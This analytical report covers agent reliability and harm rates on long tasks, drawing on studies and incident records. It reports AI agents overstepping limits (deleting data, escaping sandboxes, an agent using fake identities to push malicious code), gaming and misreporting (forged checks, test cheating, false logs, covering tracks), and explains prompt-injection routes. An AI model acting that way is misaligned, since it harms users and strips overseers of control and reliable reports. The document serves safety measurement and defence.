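Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training by trial and error makes a model aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, and because these models start each turn without their earlier reasoning in view. Deleting old turns also helped a model without reasoning, but this works only when the latest total is all the model needs. Telling models to recheck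 their work had mixed results, partly because the checks contained mistakes and used up the models' space for text.

Self-conditioning is therefore a cause of repeated errors, but current reasoning models may be largely free of it on tasks like this one. How much it matters in everyday agent work is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, looked similar, compared with 33% for online shopping and 48% for simulated household tasks. These are rough judgements, since an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons. *The Cost of Failure* also reports controlled tests in which errors left in the history affected what a model did next. And an agent that ignores its past mistakes must still deal with their results, since reasoning afresh at the next step will not restore a file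 it has deleted.

### Do long tasks fail faster than exponentially?

If mistakes cause more mistakes, success might fall with task length even faster than in the simple calculation with independent steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for this faster decline with a benchmark called HORIZON. They collected more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet. They lengthened tasks by adding unavoidable steps or by joining several tasks together.

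Success held up or declined slowly over the first few additions, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few additions, while operating-system and database tasks lasted longer. If the chance of failure per step were constant, the largest drop would come at the start, so this pattern suggests that the chance rises as the task goes on. But the additions don't all bring the same number of steps, and each level includes new tasks that may be harder for other reasons. Many of the failures also did not depend on an earlier mistake. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user tells an agent not to modify sensitive files, and much later the agent runs a script that deletes one, even though the instruction is still in the text the model can see.

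Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, make the stronger claim that success decays faster than exponentially because errors are correlated. Their formula sets an upper limit on the chance that all T steps succeed:

P(all T steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

Here ε is the chance that a step fails, and ρ measures how strongly failures tend to occur together. The formula is wrong. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed 81% of the time. If the steps always fail together, both succeed 90% of the time, but the formula gives an upper limit of 75%. For a given failure rate, runs without errors are more common when failures tend to occur together, as in the two-state model. Correlation also makes the number of errors vary more from run to run, so runs with many errors become more common too.

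Khanal and colleagues' data do not show faster-than-exponential decay either. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in four groups by length, totaling 23,392 runs. The last column below shows what to expect if the failure rate were constant, based on each model's success on the shortest tasks. The calculation assumes that the number of steps doubles from one group to the next, as they assume in their own comparisons.

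| Time a person would need | Average success | Expected with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 45.6% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 29.0% |

Success falls slightly faster than expected at first and then much more slowly. Khanal and colleagues cite Qwen3 30B, which solved 22.2% of the tasks in the third group instead of the expected 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo, which solved 12.1% in the second group instead of the expected 28.6%. But on the longest tasks, all ten models, including these two, did better than the constant rate predicts. As with METR's tasks, a mix of difficulties could slow the average decline even if each error made the next more likely within a run.

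They also report that 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on the shortest tasks ended before the first subtask was complete, compared with 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign that errors are correlated, but the same increase would also occur if the longest tasks were harder from the start.

### Can another model find the mistake?

If a single early error can ruin a run, it would help to find that error automatically. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six leading models to find the first mistake. The best model named the exact step in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed command-line runs. The models often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs but was within three steps of it in 48.7%. The best score on the much shorter science runs was 63.2%. Length had a similar effect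 in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), where accuracy at locating the first error dropped by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs.

The best judges were only slightly better at telling whether a run had failed at all than a rule that calls every run a failure, although Rahman and colleagues describe this task as far easier. They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's alarms that are correct with the share of failures it catches. Because three quarters of the command-line runs had failed, the rule would score 86% on them, and the best judge scored 88%. On the software runs the rule would score 68%, and only GPT-5.5 beat it, with 70%. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs but also raised a false alarm on about 55% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about two thirds of the failures.

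Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on labelled software and command-line runs, located mistakes better than the much larger judges. It could also do so in science runs, which were not part of its training. Most steps in a run are right, so a model can score well on average by approving everything. To prevent this, Scout's reward on failed runs was mainly the share of right steps it approved multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. This product is zero if the model approves every step.

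Scout can then choose among several attempts at the same task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a command-line benchmark of 89 tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software and from 50.1% to 53.2% on science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, success on the command-line benchmark was 84.3%.

Choosing the best attempt works only if the others did no lasting damage. Running several attempts may be safe in a test environment, but three agents that each edit the retailer's live database will leave three sets of changes. Even the winning attempt may have caused harm. In one run that counted as solved, the disk filled up and the agent made room by deleting the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run.

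That case comes from Rahman and colleagues' safety audit of all their runs, which found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Most of the actions destroyed files, data or databases, and many came late in long runs, when agents were short of space. The audit also found agents that faked success, for example by forging a passing check.

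The count of 65 is uncertain because the two AI judges disagreed more about which actions were unsafe than about anything else. The true number could also be higher, since the audit used a keyword search to find candidates and the team reports that a simple text search misses 77% of unsafe actions.

### How a million steps went right

Errors do not have to build up over a long task if something corrects them at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system completed all of them without a mistake, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

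The system prompted the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contained only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so the model never worked from a long history or its own past errors. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

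Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, and that in the worst case all the wrong answers are identical. If the winner must lead by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If 0.1% of answers are wrong, relying on a single answer per move leaves practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Accepting an answer only once it leads by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. Giving each agent several moves at once would be far more expensive, because the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

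Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more votes make it more certain to win. In a check on 10,000 moves, two separate sets of answers were never both wrong on the same move, so the errors were close to independent. In the full run, though, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, and according to the paper, a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped on their running totals, where the model's earlier answers stayed in its context. Using fresh, short requests may therefore have mattered as much as voting.

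The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move was a separate step, and each new request needed only the positions of the disks. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle without error. Work is much harder to divide when the steps have to be discovered along the way. The researchers have begun to test agents that vote on how to split up a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

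Voting works best for tasks with fixed rules, small independent decisions and clear answers. The retailer could use it to decide whether two customer records match, provided the agents vote before anyone changes the database. It would help much less with finding out why sales fell last month, because the agent has to choose what to investigate and two good answers may look quite different. Voting also would not protect the retailer from a planted email if every voting agent reads it and follows its instruction.

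## How often do long runs do harm, as opposed to merely failing?

An agent's success rate is a poor measure of danger because it doesn't record whether a run did harm. Most failed runs leave nothing worse than unfinished work. An agent that can't fix a bug wastes time and money, and the user tries again or does the job by hand. But some successful runs do damage, as when an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space and then finished its task.

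Even when agents misbehave, the damage is usually small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI model rated 40.7% of them as doing no real damage and 38.1% as causing a loss the user could recover. Another 17.1% took real effort to put right, and 3.4% did irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, and people probably post about a deleted database more readily than about a misnamed file. The collection also leaves out runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

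### What a rate per run measures

The harm rate per run is the share of runs with at least one harmful action. Most studies instead count unauthorised actions, those outside the task's scope or against its rules, because a tester can spot them without waiting for damage. Harmful and unauthorised actions overlap only partly. An agent that looks up the answers to a test breaks a rule but hurts nobody, and the furniture retailer's agent can do harm by merging two strangers' records without breaking any rule.

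The rate also depends heavily on which runs the tester counts. Some tests place something useful out of bounds and measure how often the agent uses it anyway. In ordinary use, the rate also depends on how often such an opportunity arises. If one in 500 of the retailer's runs offers a forbidden shortcut, and the agent takes it a quarter of the time, it will do so in one run in 2,000.

Tests of hacking ability fall somewhere in between. They aren't designed to provoke misbehaviour, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that they are unusually likely to produce it, because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times, often with the usual safeguards off.

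### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran seven models a total of 122 times on a hacking challenge to compare two simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs (8.2%) took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

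In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects.

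The 8.2% average combines models with very different rates. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining models took none in 44 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They were not entirely independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

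AISI's set-up contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going out of bounds. But agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, and AISI cannot be certain when they understood that their targets were real.

The absence of harm in 122 runs is only weak evidence that harm is rare. Even if the runs were independent, AISI could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2.5% of such runs cause harm. AISI also writes that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that human vigilance stopped them where no technical barrier would have.

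### Cheating on tests and on everyday jobs

AISI had already measured milder rule-breaking. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. An AI monitor searched the logs of AISI's cybersecurity tests for such attempts. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. These are minimum figures, since the monitor may have missed some attempts.

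Common ways of cheating included searching the web for solutions and probing the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that how developers train a model matters as well as its ability. Asking the agents afterwards was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of these runs but acted against outsiders in only one of its 35 runs on the live internet. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figures are consistent with most rule-breaking stopping well short of an attack.

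The security company Gray Swan measures cheating on more ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

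Differences in task length alone would not easily explain the gap between models. If GPT-6.2 Astra's tasks were ten times as long and it kept cheating at the same rate per step, it would cheat in 7.7% of runs, still far below 62.8%. But each score is an average across the 25 scenarios. An agent could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, and a company whose work resembled that scenario would see a much higher rate.

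### Temptation and plain instructions

Anthropic built a test called Siren to see what its models do when a sandbox has a security flaw. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this bait might be a password or a file. Some scenarios added a deadline or a warning about the cost of failure. Combining 26 sandboxes with different baits and pressures produced more than 1,700 scenarios, none of which gave permission to leave the sandbox. The researchers tested six models on every scenario, without the safeguards of the released products.

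The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used the outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed ("misaligned use") in only 0.6% to 1.6%, so they reached outside at least 13 times as often as they misused what they found. Earlier models misused outside material much more often. The rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, the model behind most of AISI's incident, and 12.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

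When the researchers named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and say so if the agent needed something it did not have, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed the rate by at most six percentage points, while removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered it by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Some of the boundary-crossing therefore looks more like a misreading of vague permission than a response to pressure.

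Instructions don't prevent every case, since a 68% reduction would only lower a rate of 30% to about 10%. When the researchers combined the instructions with a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action, the models reached outside it in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios, and five of the six never misused what they found.

The wording of a rule matters too. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second statement can be false, and an agent that believes it may mistake real systems for simulated ones.

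Anthropic suspects that this happened in four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers. The models' instructions described a simulation with no access to the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected to it.

### Rates outside the tempting tests

Anthropic then searched its records for more break-ins, and the rate it found depended heavily on which logs it counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 logs from cybersecurity tests where Claude might have had internet access found three of the four break-ins, or one in 47,000 logs. A wider search of 481 million logs, including training runs, found all four and nothing else as severe, or one in 120 million. Many of those logs came from runs with no connection to the outside, so the lower rate partly reflects a lack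 of opportunity. In the wider search, Claude also reviewed only the 9.2 million logs that an automatic first pass had flagged.

Evidence from everyday use is less precise. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, states that early versions of the model took forbidden actions and then tried to cover their tracks in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. At that rate, ten million interactions could still include up to 100 such cases.

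Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude in both testing and employees' own work. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judges the real-world impact minimal, but the cases are not enough to estimate how often such actions occur.

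METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, involving agents from several developers, in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR drew 18 incidents from its own capability tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases occurred during real use. Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with some deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

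The catalogue cannot show how common such incidents are. METR chose its own 18 cases because they were interesting, from a review that found more than 100 solutions involving cheating. Anthropic's published safety reports supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which may reflect how openly Anthropic reports as much as how its models behave. Companies may also have missed or withheld worse incidents.

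After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called on companies to log incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To show how often incidents happen per run, companies would also have to publish how many runs their agents made.

### A small rate over many runs

Suppose the retailer's agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, and the retailer starts 50 runs a day. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 5% on the first day, 63% over 20 working days, and more than 99.99% over a year of 250 working days. The retailer should expect 12 or 13 incidents in that year.

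| Incidents per run | Chance of at least one in 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A company that cuts the rate tenfold and then increases its use a hundredfold will have ten times as many incidents as before.

The retailer would almost certainly have an incident during the year, but a severe one is less likely. If its incidents were as severe as those in the user reports, 3.4% of which did irreversible or critical harm, the chance of at least one severe incident in the year would be about 35%. The runs may also not be independent. A single planted email could affect a whole day's runs, which would make quiet months more likely and bad days much worse.

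### Do longer runs do more harm?

There is little evidence on whether an agent is more likely to act unsafely at step 400 than at step 4. AISI, Gray Swan and Anthropic report their rates per run or per scenario, not per step. Rahman and colleagues' audit found that many unsafe actions came late in long runs, but it counted only 65 unsafe actions in all.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's work. Without the same figure for short tasks, this does not show that cheating becomes more common as tasks get longer.

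Even if cheating makes up a higher share of successes on long tasks, that could be misleading, because the share covers only successful runs. Suppose an agent succeeds by cheating in 5% of runs at every length, and succeeds honestly on 75% of short tasks and 25% of long ones. Cheating then accounts for 6% of its successes on short tasks and 17% on long ones, although the agent cheats no more often on long tasks.

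Long runs could also become more dangerous because the agent loses its safety instructions. When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the agent's software may replace older text with a summary, a process called context compression. If the summary omits the retailer's rule against deleting records, the agent continues without that rule. If each compression had a 98% chance of keeping the rule, the rule would have only a 67% chance of surviving 20 compressions. The software can prevent this by adding the original rules back after every compression. That would not help in cases like the one from the HORIZON benchmark, where the agent deleted a protected file while the instruction was still in its context.

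When Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, it too had a clear instruction from its user to freeze the code and make no changes, according to theorydelta, a field guide that cites the AI Incident Database. The agent then replaced the deleted data with 4,000 fake user records and wrote false logs. The guide concludes that constraints based on instructions fail, but this one case shows only that they can fail, and Anthropic's tests suggest that they often work.

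In the similar accident at PocketOS, help from the firm's cloud provider limited the loss.

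## Does risk grow with the number of tools, permissions and cooperating agents?

An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of tools, so 5 tools make 10 pairs and 50 tools make 1,225. Combinations matter because harm can come from a series of actions that are all authorised, as Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. The furniture retailer may want its agent to read the customer database and to send email, but not to email the database to a stranger.

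The number of pairs greatly overstates the danger, though, because few combinations are harmful. Suppose the retailer's agent has 50 tools, of which 20 read customer data, 29 bring in text written by outsiders and one sends messages out. Of the 19,600 possible sets of three tools, 580 contain one of each kind. If the retailer removes the tool that sends messages, that number drops to zero, and the agent's remaining 49 tools, which still form 1,176 pairs, could be less dangerous than just three tools with one of each kind.

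In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the range of tools as one of seven design choices that affect an agent's security. The others include how far the agent relies on outside data, how sensitive its access is and whether it can change things or only read them. Like Microsoft's security team, they warn that more tools give attackers more ways in, but they don't estimate how much risk each tool adds.

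### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns about agents that can read private data, take in text that an attacker might have written, and send information out. Language models cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from those in the material they read, so prompt injection can make such an agent look up private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three capabilities is missing. The risk therefore jumps when a new tool completes the set, and more tools of the same kinds add much less.

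A single tool can be enough to create risk. Willison describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read private code, read public bug reports, which anyone can file, and publish changes.

An agent's ability to send information out can be hard to spot. In later posts, Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those messages could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could leak links to the user's files. The agent in Notion, a note-taking app, could leak data through its web search tool, because a search can contain private information. A company that judges its tools by their names may therefore miss the one that completes the trifecta.

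Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs either supervision, such as a person approving its actions, or a new session that starts without the earlier text. Meta's example is an agent that manages someone's email. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or have a person check each draft to a new recipient.

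The retailer's agent has all three properties, since it reads customers' emails, has access to the database and writes changes. One session could extract new addresses from the emails and another could update the database. But the second session is safe only if it receives nothing except addresses, because an instruction planted in an email could otherwise be passed on with them. Defences that control how information flows between sessions deal with this problem.

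Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it covers damage as well as theft. But the rule would still have allowed the combination that led to the deletion of PocketOS's database. Deleting the data required access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it, with no outsider involved. Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

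McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that agents in use at companies often already have all three parts of the trifecta. For those companies, removing one part would reduce risk more than refusing to add another tool.

How much the risk rises also depends on how often the model obeys planted instructions. In August 2026 Willison reported on a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions automatically instead of asking the user to approve each one. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for such attacks is probably below about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 scenarios, and if repeated attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 4%. Even at a rate of 0.4%, an attacker who can keep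 sending emails is likely to succeed eventually. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a third-party software package's installation instructions.

### More tools, more wrong choices

Agents also make more mistakes when they have more tools to choose from, but the error rate grows much more slowly than the number of tools. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model that saw every available tool chose the right one 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% of the time with 640. The number of tools rose about 43-fold, while the error rate rose less than threefold, from 7.6% to 21.8%. The error rate increased by an average of about 2.6 percentage points each time the number of tools doubled.

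Other tests found effects ranging from almost none to very large. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) reports that Kate and colleagues tested models with 49 to 741 tools in 2025 and found that performance dropped by 7% to 85%. But *ToolDreamer* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 performed consistently as the number of tools grew from 10, until Qwen3 ran out of context space beyond 50 tools and GPT-4.1 reached its provider's limit of 128.

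The extra tools in that test were chosen at random, which probably explains much of the difference. A model looking for a currency converter is unlikely to pick a weather forecast tool by mistake. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studied packaged skills, which resemble tools with longer descriptions, and found that accuracy declined mainly because skills were easy to confuse. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that wrong choices are especially common when tools have similar names. Tool descriptions also take up space, and in one example, 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a request.

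Showing the model fewer tools helps it choose the right one, up to a point. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from short lists that varied in length with the request, and 87.1% of the time when it always saw five. On requests where the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9%. But a short list can leave out the right tool, as the fixed list of five did whenever the software ranked that tool between sixth and twentieth.

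These studies measure wrong choices, most of which do no harm. If the retailer's agent opens the stock list instead of the customer list, it can try again, but if it confuses "archive record" with "delete record", the first mistake may be irreversible. One tool that deletes records can therefore add more risk than 100 that only read them, even if it hardly changes the error rate.

### More tools for an attacker to use

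The number of tools also affects prompt injection, because an attacker can use only the tools that the agent can call. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested an agent built on a Qwen model in three set-ups, with 108 runs each. Planted instructions succeeded in 14.8% of runs in one set-up, 9.3% in another and none in the third, where software called a router first selected about 2.4 tools on average for the agent. The agent was no better at recognising an attack, but it usually lacked the tool the attacker needed.

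This was a small pilot with six tasks, and only one style of attack worked. It also exposed a weakness in the method. When the researchers added a malicious tool with an instruction in its description to select it for every task, a router built on a language model selected it in all 39 tasks. The router never selected the tool when it had either of two milder descriptions. A shorter list of tools limits an attacker only if the attacker cannot influence what is on it, so a router should not decide an agent's permissions.

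An attacker's chance of success can also vary from one tool call to the next. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) planted an instruction in the result of one tool call per run, with 20 runs for each position. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, followed the instruction in 60% of runs when it came in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and none in the fourth or fifth. At these rates, and assuming the calls are independent, an attacker who could plant instructions in all five results would succeed 71% of the time, compared with 99% if every call were as vulnerable as the first. The paper treats only the first three calls as part of the normal sequence, so the agent may seldom have reached the last two.

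### How errors grow in a team

Companies also add agents, often giving each one part of a job. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the arithmetic of independent steps to such a team, with n agents in place of n steps. If each part is wrong with probability p, and a coordinator catches and corrects a share d of the errors,

P(the team fails) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

Without a coordinator to catch errors, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent doing one part. If four agents are each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, the team fails 18.5% of the time. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the team fails 4.9% of the time, about as often as one of those agents alone on its part.

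In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and MIT compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to software repair. In independent teams, nobody compared the agents' results before combining them. In centralised teams, one agent directed and checked the others. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another, and hybrid teams used both central direction and debate. Each team had the same total text budget as a single agent.

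| | Tasks solved | Failures, compared with one agent | "Error amplification" in the logs | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in the logs, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. It does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed at 53.4% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams failed at about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the average success rates in the table imply an even smaller increase for teams that check their work. The log-based figure also did not predict success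 once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

Checking did reduce errors. Teams that had a coordinator or whose agents debated made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, whereas independent teams made 4.6% more. But teamwork also introduced new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

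The kind of task mattered more than either effect. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse.

In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents also seemed to struggle more on tasks with many tools, because coordination used up some of the limited text the agents needed for the tools. This result is not statistically reliable because the study used only six sets of tasks. Their most robust finding is that teams rarely help once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer models may have passed that point on many of these tasks.

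### When messages between agents go wrong

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Messages Go Wrong* that team structure had a much larger effect when they deliberately damaged the messages between agents. They ran teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, and in most runs they dropped, delayed, shortened or altered one message. Under these faults, a "flat" team succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a chain and 3.2% for a hierarchy.

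The "flat" team was the same chain with one extra connection, rather than a group of equals. In the chain, a worker's results passed through a verifier to the agent that made the decision. In the flat team, the worker also sent an undamaged copy straight to that last agent. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the message that carried the worker's results onwards, which the extra connection duplicated. When that message was lost, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the other teams', but the difference was less than one point when the fault came before the worker had produced its results.

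The experiment therefore shows that a second route to the same information helps, but not that flat teams are better in general. In a smaller test, the flat team succeeded in all 18 runs when one route was damaged and in none when every route was damaged. Switching to a different model fixed only 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, whereas switching to the flat team fixed 19% to 27%.

A second route did little about silent failures, in which the agents carry on as if nothing had happened. These made up 17.6% of runs in the chain and 16.6% in the flat team. They usually occurred when a message was readable but had something missing or wrong, so no agent noticed a problem. Not all would matter to a user. In one example, the final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the required evidence had disappeared.

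### Planted content that spreads

An attacker can also use one agent to reach others. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents and found that instructions planted in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that spread from the first agent to the rest succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage when they worked. Connecting agents can thus make the worst harm larger even if it barely changes the chance of an attack succeeding.

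Planted content can spread between agents that have no direct contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that worked for different people, had private memories, and were connected only by the ordinary files their users exchanged. An assistant that read a contaminated file could remember the planted content and copy it into files it wrote later. In simulations with 30 assistants, three received a contaminated file at the start. The content reached 60% to 80% of assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those on the two most susceptible models. The longest chains of transmission had eight links.

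The number of affected assistants grew roughly in a straight line, by about one every two time steps, even though each assistant affected early on passed the content to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, a rate that would compound if it continued. Assistants usually adopted the content when they opened a contaminated file, but most of the files they opened were clean. More than half of the affected assistants passed the content to nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the spread. How widely people share files therefore matters more than the number of assistants, and screening the most widely read files first could stop much of the spread.

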